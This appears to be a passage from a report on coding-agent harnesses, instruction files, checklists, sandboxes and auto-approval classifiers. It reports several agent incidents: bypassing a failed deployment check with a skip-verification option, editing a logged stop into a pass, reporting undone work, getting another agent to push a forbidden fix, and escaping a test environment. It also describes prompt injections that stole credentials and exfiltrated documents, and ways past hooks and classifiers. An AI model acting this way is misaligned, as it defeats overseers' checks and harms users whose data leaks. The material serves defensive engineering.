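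The best-known project was a web browser built from scratch. The system ran for a week without intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that people could only stop a run, not steer it. One agent switched off JavaScript because the engine wasn't ready.

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a blogger tried to build it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that recent pull requests had been merged with failing CI. Lin later explained that Cursor had deliberately accepted a small, steady rate of errors, because when the harness had required every commit to be perfect, one typo could stall the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it. He recommends a separate branch where an agent regularly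 repairs a snapshot before release. Without such a branch, a visitor could not tell a temporary error from a program that had never worked.

The browser did run within days, and Willison watched it load Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. By July, Lin described it as a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Willison (2026) reported that in the same month as the original announcement, one engineer with one agent produced a solid basic browser engine in three days. It took 20,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million for Cursor's swarm.

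Cursor's strongest evidence comes from *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, in which Lin compared the old harness with a new one in July. Both had four hours to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. The researchers tried four combinations of models and graded the results with a large test suite that the agents didn't know about. The new harness passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

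Running Grok 4.5, the old harness produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing edits to the same code) in under two hours, before Cursor paused it. The new harness produced fewer than a thousand in four hours. It records design decisions in shared documents, assigns a neutral agent to resolve clashes and splits up files that grow too large. Cursor was testing its own product, and SQLite has an unusually complete specification. Still, both harnesses used the same models, so the harness is the most likely cause of the difference in conflicts.

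### How much a harness changes the result

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of a similar idea in *Harness-of-Harness*. Their system calls an existing, unmodified harness such as Codex three times in each loop. A planner chooses a small improvement, a developer builds it, and a tester examines a frozen copy that it cannot edit. The planner receives the tester's report at the start of the next loop. All three roles use the same model.

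After three loops, this arrangement beat a single ordinary run on three benchmarks, with three different pairs of harness and model. More passes alone might explain that, so the researchers also prompted an ordinary session of Codex with GPT-5.5 to continue for a second and third pass on 45 tasks that asked for complete video games.

| Development passes | Ordinary session, score out of 100 | Tokens (millions) | Harness-of-Harness, score out of 100 | Tokens (millions) |
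|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.59 | 59.7 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 4.56 | 64.8 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.33 | 71.5 | 8.41 |

Two loops of Harness-of-Harness scored higher than three ordinary passes and used fewer tokens. The tester cannot have contributed to the ten-point lead in the first row, because no developer has seen a test report after only one loop. That lead must come from the planner and from the developer's instructions to test while building. On a second benchmark, which asks agents to rebuild a program and grades them with hidden tests, the first loop accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain in each of the three pairs. Feedback mattered more for the games, where the three-loop score fell by 6.3 points when the planner no longer received the test evidence.

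Yan and colleagues also let the system build a first-person shooter over more than 70 loops, with humans intervening only to restore network and API access. The system produced a playable game, but there was no ordinary run to compare it with.

Other studies keep the model fixed and swap one ready-made harness for another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work and allows up to eight hours per task. The average score was 0.57 with the harness OpenHands, 0.49 with Claude Code and 0.30 with Pi. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the model passed 36, 31 and 19 tasks, respectively. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found an even larger gap on LOCA-Bench, which tests agents with very long contexts. Averaged over four models, the success rate was 57% with Codex and between 15% and 25% with three other harnesses.

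BOBA-Bench, by contrast, found that richer harnesses did not help. Cuadron and Gupta ran their main experiment in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness with one command-line tool and no context management. They then repeated 58 chains of requests with four models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi. No model completed more chains in these harnesses, and some completed up to 29 percentage points fewer. The models mostly failed at the same requests as in mini-swe-agent.

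Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give a reason to distrust small differences in either direction. Most comparisons run each pair of model and harness once, although the same pair's score can vary by several points between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

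### Where the gains come from

The gap between 36 tasks and 19 is too large to be chance, so the harness must matter in some settings and hardly at all in others. This is most likely because a harness helps when it removes whatever is limiting the agent.

Running out of context is rarely the obstacle in BOBA-Bench. The benchmark starts a new session for every request and provides a detailed specification each time, and an agent typically makes between 9 and 37 model calls per request. This setup already does much of what Anthropic's November harness does, which is to cut a project into small features and clear the context between them. A richer harness adds tools and compaction that such short sessions barely need. The agents fail because they don't detect errors in their work, and none of the three harnesses alerts them to those errors.

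Longer tasks depend more on basic harness settings, such as output limits. Liu and Han found that one model did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode on a larger set of tasks, and the shortfall was associated with answers that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. *Finding the Right Fit* raised the same kind of limit for OpenHands, whose default would have cut output off at 16,000 tokens, but left the other packaged harnesses at their defaults. This may account for part of OpenHands's lead. A maintainer who sees an agent do badly on long tasks should probably check such settings before adding more agents.

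Harness-of-Harness and Anthropic's planner address a different problem, where the request is vague and the agent builds too little. Their benchmarks also give partial credit, so a game that goes from broken to decent gains many points, whereas BOBA-Bench counts a chain as failed if a single hidden test fails at the end. A harness could easily raise scores a lot on those benchmarks without improving its BOBA-Bench result.

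The effect also depends on the model. In Liu and Han's study, the OpenCode harness did badly with one model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. Cursor planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite experiment but left it out because it went into runaway spirals under prompts written for other models. A harness should therefore be retested whenever the model changes, preferably with repeated runs. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

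Cuadron and Gupta didn't try a harness with a separate planner and evaluator, so nobody knows how many of their chains one would save. An evaluator that uses the web shop could log in as two customers and compare the exported files. It would probably catch the flaw if the sprint contract required each file to contain only one customer's orders. If the contract required only that the button download a file, the evaluator could click the button, receive the file and pass the sprint.

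## Do written instructions and checklists keep an agent on track?

An evaluator can check the Export button against the rule about customers' data only if someone has written that rule where the agents will read it. Teams that run agents for hours therefore write standing instructions, plans, records of decisions, and lists of conditions that a task must meet before it counts as done. Agents act on this text, but inconsistently, and experiments so far have found that it has little effect on whether their code passes its tests.

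### What teams write down

The most common document is the instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and Codex reads AGENTS.md. For the wholesaler's web shop, the file might give the command that runs the tests, name the folder for database queries and state that customers may see only their own orders.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how an instruction file reaches the model. Claude Code inserts the file into a message near the start of the conversation, under a preamble telling the model to follow the instructions exactly as written. Codex does much the same, with a milder preamble. The model sees the existing code only later, as output from a tool that opens files. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't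 take over the agent.

For jobs that last hours, some teams also have the agent keep an execution plan. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, reproduces the company's template. The agent has to keep four sections up to date as it works: Progress, Surprises & Discoveries, Decision Log, and Outcomes & Retrospective. The plan must contain enough for an agent with no memory of earlier sessions, or a human novice, to produce a working result from it. In OpenAI's *code modernization* guide, AGENTS.md directs the agent to PLANS.md, which explains how to write such a plan.

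A feature list records what works, and a decision log adds the reasons for the agent's choices. If the agent leaves cancelled orders out of the export and logs why, the session that builds the accountants' version is less likely to put them back by accident.

Completion checklists define when the agent may stop. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a process in which an agent builds one checklist item at a time and runs a set of tests after each. The agent may stop only when every test passes and every item is built or explicitly deferred. It may defer an item only if the item doesn't apply to the target system, which prevents it from postponing items that turn out to be hard.

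### OpenAI's 100-line file

The best-known arrangement comes from a team at OpenAI that had Codex write every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that the team first tried one big AGENTS.md and gave it up for four reasons:

- The file took up context that the task and the code needed, so the agent missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones.
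- When the file marked everything as important, nothing stood out, and agents imitated whatever code was nearby.
- The rules went out of date. Agents couldn't tell which still held, and people stopped maintaining them.
- A program can't easily check one long block of text for gaps, outdated passages or missing owners.

The team's slogan became "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual". They cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines that mostly point to other files. A docs folder holds the design documents, with an index of which ones someone has verified. It also holds product specifications, a description of the database, and separate files on security, reliability and quality. Execution plans for complex work have their own subfolder, divided into active and completed plans, next to a list of known shortcuts that still need fixing.

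CI jobs check that the folder is up to date and correctly linked. An agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. When a written rule proves too weak, the team turns it into an automatic check, such as a linter (a program that scans code for forbidden patterns).

In the web shop, the short file might tell the agent to read the security document before changing anything that handles orders. That saves context in sessions that don't involve orders, but the agent may not open the document when it should. Smyth and colleagues found that agents skipped files in two thirds of reviews where the task was to read them.

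Lopopolo reports about 1,500 merged pull requests and single runs of more than six hours, but does not compare these results with those from the long file or from no file at all. The four reasons come from one team's experience, though other researchers have since tested parts of them.

### Little effect on whether the code passes

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, was the first large test of instruction files, which more than 60,000 open-source repositories already had. It tested four pairings of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task without a file and with one that a model had generated. On the 138 tasks, agents also tried the developers' own file.

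Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. None of the changes in success rate was distinguishable from chance. If the developers' files made no difference, a gap as large as theirs would still appear about one time in five.

The instruction files did change how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out generated files and writing down only what an agent can't learn from the project itself.

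The experiment could have detected a large gain in passing tests, but because each agent attempted each task only once, it could not settle whether developers' files bring a gain of two or three percent. It covered only Python, whose usual tools the models can already use well, and used models from 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tests also didn't check many of the rules that teams put in these files, such as which logging function to use.

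*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared three ways of giving agents the same kind of information, using real tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted every task three times under each condition.

| Information supplied | Claude Code: runs passed | Codex: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 (53%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
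| The whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 (56%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Topic pages to open when needed | 25 of 45 (56%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |

The experiment had only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a useful effect. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

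Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests and found none in which a fact from an instruction file would have prevented the failure. In one, the task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that tries again after the login fails. This was a poor design choice unrelated to the repository's conventions.

One repository's file did contain a warning that changed how the agent worked: the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it in the prompt, and it finished about 24% sooner with the file. Khatri found this only after the fact and in a handful of tasks, but it fits the advice from ETH Zurich. A file is most useful for things that an agent would otherwise learn slowly or not at all, such as the web shop's rule about customers' data if the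 code doesn't already make it obvious.

### One simple rule, followed two thirds of the time

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code obeys a written rule, which is a separate question from whether its code passes tests. The rule, placed in CLAUDE.md, was unambiguous: begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions for the comment.

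The agent never added the comment without the instruction, but typically added it to about two thirds of functions when instructed. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around within it, added more instruction files, and in some sessions had a second file forbid such comments. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence is fairly strong that length and contradiction don't matter, but for the rule's position and the number of files, the data rule out only effects above about six percentage points.

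That result is evidence against the first of OpenAI's reasons for a short file, at least up to 500 lines. But the experiment tested only one rule, and the rest of the file was filler. A real file of that length contains many rules that the agent has to follow together.

The odds that the agent included the comment also fell during a session, by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69% after ten more functions and 56% after twenty.

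The actual decline was much less regular. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and hadn't set out to test for it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. Compliance fell steeply while the agent built an analytics page, but showed no steady decline while it added a login system. Compliance also differed more between tasks than between any two versions of the file, from 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 71% on the analytics page. The experiment can't show whether an agent would remember a rule that protects customers' data better than a rule to add a pointless comment.

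### Following every rule at once

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to complete 358 bug fixes and features from real projects, each with about eight requirements on how to do the work. In a typical task, the agent might have to change only certain files, reproduce the bug before fixing it, add a test and report the commands it ran. Programs and model judges then checked the code and the log of the run.

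The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the harness Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 19% of tasks. If failures were independent, an agent that met each of eight requirements 70% of the time would meet all eight on about 6% of tasks (0.7⁸), so the failures must cluster in some tasks. Small failure rates add up, as they do in BOBA-Bench's chains. With independent failures, an agent would have to satisfy each item on a ten-item checklist about 99% of the time to complete the whole list 90% of the time.

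Most failures involved the order of work, the use of tools or the final report. A reviewer who looks only at the finished code won't see most of these. The requirements had almost no effect on whether agents solved the task, raising the success rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Models wrote the requirements, but five engineers judged 96% of a sample to be realistic.

### Prohibitions and duties

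The phrasing of a rule may affect how long an agent follows it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules. Three of the rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and the other five forbade something, such as using bullet points. The models received the rules once, near the start.

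Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, but in only a third by turn 16 and a fifth by turn 25. The required incident number appeared in every reply. A likely reason for the difference is that the model can copy a required phrase from its earlier replies, whereas leaving out bullet points gives it nothing to copy. Gamage thinks the main cause is that the rules get less of the model's attention as the conversation grows, but acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

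The title claims more than the data support. Gamage tested twelve models but recorded results rule by rule for only four, and one of those, Gemma 4, almost never broke a rule. The other three failed mostly by using bullet points, which were banned. Mistral also got worse at avoiding code blocks, but the models nearly always obeyed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person. Two of the models also often broke a positive rule by leaving out a required closing tag.

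Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance drops below half, which would mean about every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. A maintainer could also replace a prohibition with a requirement that at least gives a reviewer something to check. For example, "Never export another customer's orders" could become "name the line that limits each query to the logged-in customer".

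### Rules that outlive their reasons

An agent that follows its instruction file also follows the outdated parts. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the code used another. For example, the file might call for plain print statements when every module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

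Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, no agent rewrote working code, and the tests passed in every run. But in all 40 projects, the code was right and the documentation was wrong. In the web shop, the documentation may correctly limit customers to seeing their own orders while the export function includes other customers' orders. An agent told to trust the code could copy that leak into the next feature. The added sentence is safer if it covers only style and names the rules that always take precedence over the code.

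Removing outdated rules is hard. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. They made about two thirds of deletions in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file, after which the file began to grow again.

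Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare to delete it. Leaving out one rule at a time doesn't reliably show which are unnecessary, because two rules may cover the same problem. Each looks unnecessary while the other is there, but removing both brings the problem back. To be certain, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations. The histories fit this account, since the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If rules were deleted because they became obsolete, older ones should disappear faster.

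The proposed remedy is to add a comment beside each rule recording the failure that led to it. Only 0.9% of the instructions had a recorded reason. In a simulation where models maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds, files without comments were about three times as long as necessary by the end, while files with comments stayed within 2% of the ideal length. Both kinds of file satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the files shorter but didn't improve compliance in the simulation.

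A smaller test used real instruction files from 11 repositories, with comments giving the reasons for instructions, which a model had reconstructed from each project's history. Agents satisfied 44.2% of the instructions that judges checked after a model pruned the files using these comments, compared with 37.6% after pruning without comments and 42.1% with the original files. Knowing the reasons seems to help mainly by preventing bad deletions.

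### Few experiments test checklists directly

Few studies have tested this directly by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without a completion checklist or a required decision log. *ANCHOR* comes closest, but its requirements restrict how an agent works and were not meant to help it finish. The process in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* combines its checklist with tests and coding standards, so a good result would not show which of them helped.

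The most detailed field evidence comes from Abdo and Brom's *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026). They required Claude Code to write a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and approved each document before the next stage. A main agent then gave each task to a fresh session and listed the files that session could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory. If it found an undeclared change, it was supposed to record the change and stop.

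The documents were useful for resuming work. One project ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, and when sessions ran out of context, work continued from the ticked boxes and the log. But the main agent judged its own checks. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four of those cases, though many of the changes were harmless, such as temporary files from a cloud-storage program. In one case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log.

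Keeping a record also doesn't help if nobody reads it. In a book project, the agent noted in four tasks that the text never mentioned two of the figures. The main agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work, five of which produced books or papers instead of software. They designed the workflow, were its only users and had no comparison group. Their logs can show where the written controls failed, but not how much worse the work would have gone without those controls.

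### A checklist for the Export button

Agents often report work they haven't done, so a ticked box alone is weak evidence that the work is complete. A useful checklist item requires the agent to produce something that a person or program can check without relying on the agent's word.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) uses a strict definition of finished work that a team could adapt. The agent must have made a change and declared it finished. Two named checks must each have passed on the final version of the code in their latest run, and both must pass again after the agent has stopped. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from the files, identifies the version, so a test that passed before the last edit doesn't count. A check that crashed before it reached the code counts as unknown.

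The maintainer of the web shop might write the following ten items. The agent can only assert the first four.

| Item | What someone else can check |
|---|---|
| 1. I understood the request and the project's rules | Nothing (the log shows only which files the agent opened) |
| 2. I considered how customers' data could leak | Nothing |
| 3. I handled all the edge cases | Nothing, because "all" has no list behind it |
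| 4. The code is easy to maintain | Nothing beyond the agent's opinion |
| 5. A test with two customers confirms that each gets only their own orders | The test, which must fail when someone removes the restriction |
| 6. All tests pass on the final version | The CI result for that exact commit |
| 7. The pull request names the line that limits the query to the logged-in customer | The line itself |
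| 8. The change affects only the orders page, the export function and their tests | The list of changed files |
| 9. A sample export from a test account opens in a spreadsheet program | The attached file |
| 10. The decision log explains how the export treats cancelled orders | The entry, and whether the code agrees with it |

Checkable evidence may still miss the problem. The leaking version of the export would pass items 6, 8 and 10, and it would also pass item 9 if the test database held only one customer. Items 5 and 7 expose the leak because they cover the property that matters.

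Some of the assertions can be rewritten. Item 2 could require the agent to list every query in the change that reads orders, with the line that restricts each one. Item 3 could name the cases to test, such as a customer with no orders or a product name that contains a comma. Item 1 could ask the agent to state in the pull request who may export which orders, where the maintainer would notice a wrong answer. Item 4 is a matter of judgement, so the maintainer should take it off the agent's list and leave it to a reviewer.

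## Which limits should tools enforce?

In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code added a required comment to about two thirds of the functions it wrote, and a program counted the omissions. The same program could have run before every commit and kept incomplete functions out of the repository by rejecting any change with a missing comment, though the agent would still have omitted some comments.

A written rule works only if the model acts on it, and compliance can fade during a long session. A rule enforced by tools doesn't depend on the model's memory, but it works only if the agent can't switch off the check, which agents sometimes try to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification.

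### Checks on the code

The easiest tool to add is a linter whose error messages explain how to fix the error. In the web shop, the message might read "Page code may not query the database. Use the orders module." The harness adds this message to the conversation, so the model sees the rule just after breaking it, rather than only in a file it loaded hours earlier. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler calls such messages "a positive kind of prompt injection", after the attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Her follow-up article, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), applies the idea to JavaScript code. According to daily.dev's summary, her linter flags long files and complex functions, and its messages help the agent judge whether a warning deserves a fix.

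A boundary test checks which parts of a program use which other parts. It fails if, for example, the code for a web page opens the database directly. Hooks can run the test before a commit or when the agent tries to end its session, and required CI can repeat it before a merge. These three checks differ mainly in how easily an agent could bypass them.

| Arrangement | When the check runs | How an agent could get past it |
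|---|---|---|
| Instruction to run the linter and tests | When the agent chooses | By not running them |
| Pre-commit hook | Before each commit | By using Git's option to skip hooks |
| Hook in the harness | Before a tool call or at the end of a session | By editing the hook, if the agent can write to its files |
| Required CI | On every pull request | By weakening the tests in the same pull request |

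In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports that some customers use a hook to require a security review before the agent can continue. Anthropic puts its required review in CI. CI seems the better place for a rule that must hold, as long as a person has to approve any change to the checks.

### OpenAI's fixed layers

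The OpenAI team whose product Codex wrote from scratch relies heavily on such checks. Lopopolo writes that the team divides each business area of the program into six ordered layers: types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction along that order. Functions that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Custom linters, also written by Codex, and structural tests reject any other dependency. Further rules cover logging, naming and file size.

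Inside these boundaries the agent has a lot of freedom. For instance, it must check the format of data where it enters the program, but it can choose which library to use.

The team needs strict boundaries because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. Engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Now background agents look for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to fix it. A person can review most of these in under a minute. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers.

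The same team lets few checks block a merge, reasoning that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. This policy is easier to defend for an internal test product than for the web shop, where nobody can undo a leak. Lopopolo doesn't compare the codebase with one with looser rules, and says the team doesn't know how the architecture will hold up over years.

Layers alone would not stop the web shop's leak, since an export function can sit in the right layer and still fetch every order. The maintainer could require all code to read orders through one module whose functions take a customer as an argument. A type checker would then reject a call that omits the customer. An agent could still add an unrestricted function to that module, so the safest place for the rule is the database. PostgreSQL's row-level security, for example, can limit every query to the rows that a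 policy allows. With the right policy, the faulty export would contain only the customer's own orders.

### Computed and judged checks

Böckeler divides her guides and sensors again, by whether a program computes the result or a model has to interpret something.

| | Computed | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Guide, before the agent acts | A script that sets up a new page with the correct structure | An instruction file or a how-to document |
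| Sensor, after the agent acts | A linter, type checker or boundary test | A review by a second model |

Computed sensors finish in seconds or less and give reliable results. They catch duplicated code, overly complex functions, missing test coverage and forbidden dependencies. A model can partly catch problems of meaning, such as redundant tests or an over-engineered solution, but Böckeler considers this too expensive and unreliable to run on every commit. Where possible, a computed sensor should therefore enforce any rule that must never be broken.

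Most of her examples are about keeping code maintainable. She is much less satisfied with checks on whether a program does what its users need, because teams rely on tests that the agent wrote. Older codebases often need automatic checks most and are the hardest to add them to. When a sensor never reports a problem, the team can't easily tell whether the code is good or the sensor is useless.

### Finding planted flaws in a stricter codebase

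Strict rules may also help reviewers see mistakes. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) tested this in July with two versions of a 500-line Python program that behaved identically. The unconstrained version had default linter settings and loose types. The constrained version had strict linters and type checkers, data objects that can't change after creation, and types that specify which values are allowed. It also stated each module's rules at the top of the module instead of in a separate document.

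Both versions contained the same 11 planted flaws, none of which the program's tests or automatic checks detected. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a model small enough to run on a home computer. It examined one function at a time and answered several narrow questions about each, such as whether the code matched its description. In half the conditions, it also received the output of a simple documentation tool that describes the other code a function uses.

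| Codebase | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

One flaw was in a function that calculates results for each category of question. It worked only if the data was sorted by category, as the test data happened to be. The constrained module stated that the data could come in any order, so the reviewer could see that the code broke this rule. Without that statement, the reviewer missed the flaw. Winninger acknowledges that some of the gain therefore comes from putting documentation next to the code rather than from enforcement.

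The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% means four more flaws were found. Either the tool or the constrained code alone was enough to expose two of them, one needed the tool, and one needed the constrained code. If the changes had made no real difference, all four differing results would still point the same way by chance one time in eight. The constrained code also caused some false alarms, about one in nine without the tool.

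The wording of the review prompt mattered at least as much. In an earlier trial with eight flaws, the reviewer got a single general prompt for each function. It found five flaws in the unconstrained code and only four in the constrained code with the tool. The experiment is a reason to try strict types and nearby documentation, which take little effort, but it's too small to show how much they help. It also didn't measure whether agents make fewer mistakes when writing code under such rules.

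### Sandboxes and credentials

A command can do damage before there is any code to review. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. The company puts most of its engineering effort into limits, because a model that judges actions will always miss some harmful ones.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Commands inside the sandbox need no approval, which cut permission prompts by 84%. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. Codex can write to development folders and contact expected websites, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Read-only commands, such as listing pull requests, run without approval. Administrators set the outer limits, which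 users can't override.

A security exercise at Anthropic showed why limits have to hold even when an instruction seems to come from the user. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. A check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing request would have stopped the theft.

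Sandboxes have gaps too. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher hid instructions and an access key in a file, and the agent uploaded the user's documents to the key holder's Anthropic account. Before approving a site, a maintainer should ask what an agent could do there as well as who owns it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment altogether.

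Strict limits also make agents less successful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, with and without restrictions modelled on those of large companies. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could reach only listed websites and could write to only a few folders. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

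Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under that policy, which accounts for part of the loss. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only when commands failed. Removing administrator rights alone lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%, and the full policy lowered it only slightly further, to 53.9%. Ordinary work on a web application probably suffers less because it seldom requires administrator rights, but a maintainer should expect some tasks to take longer and should tell the agent which limits apply.

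Credentials need their own limits, because a password or access token works from anywhere. At Anthropic, an agent that investigates alerts can write documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems, but it can't release a fix. According to Clinton, after a model upgrade the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. The request reached a human reviewer, who stopped it. In practice, an agent's permissions include whatever it can get other agents to do.

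### Approval prompts and automatic approval

Actions outside the sandbox traditionally need a person's approval. Users approved 93% of these requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in the later ones. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's study with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

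Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and many of these rules let any Python or Node program run. Such a program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

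Both companies now let a model approve an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. Its quick yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

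The slower step reduces wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

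A wrongful block normally does little harm, since the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code prompts a person to take over. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run instead, so a job meant to run overnight may stop after an hour.

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a reviewing model checks only the agent's requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. OpenAI's testers have misled the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

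The first independent test of auto mode gave a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that made the goal clear but not how far the agent could go. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

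| Dangerous actions in the test | Approver | Share missed | Tested by |
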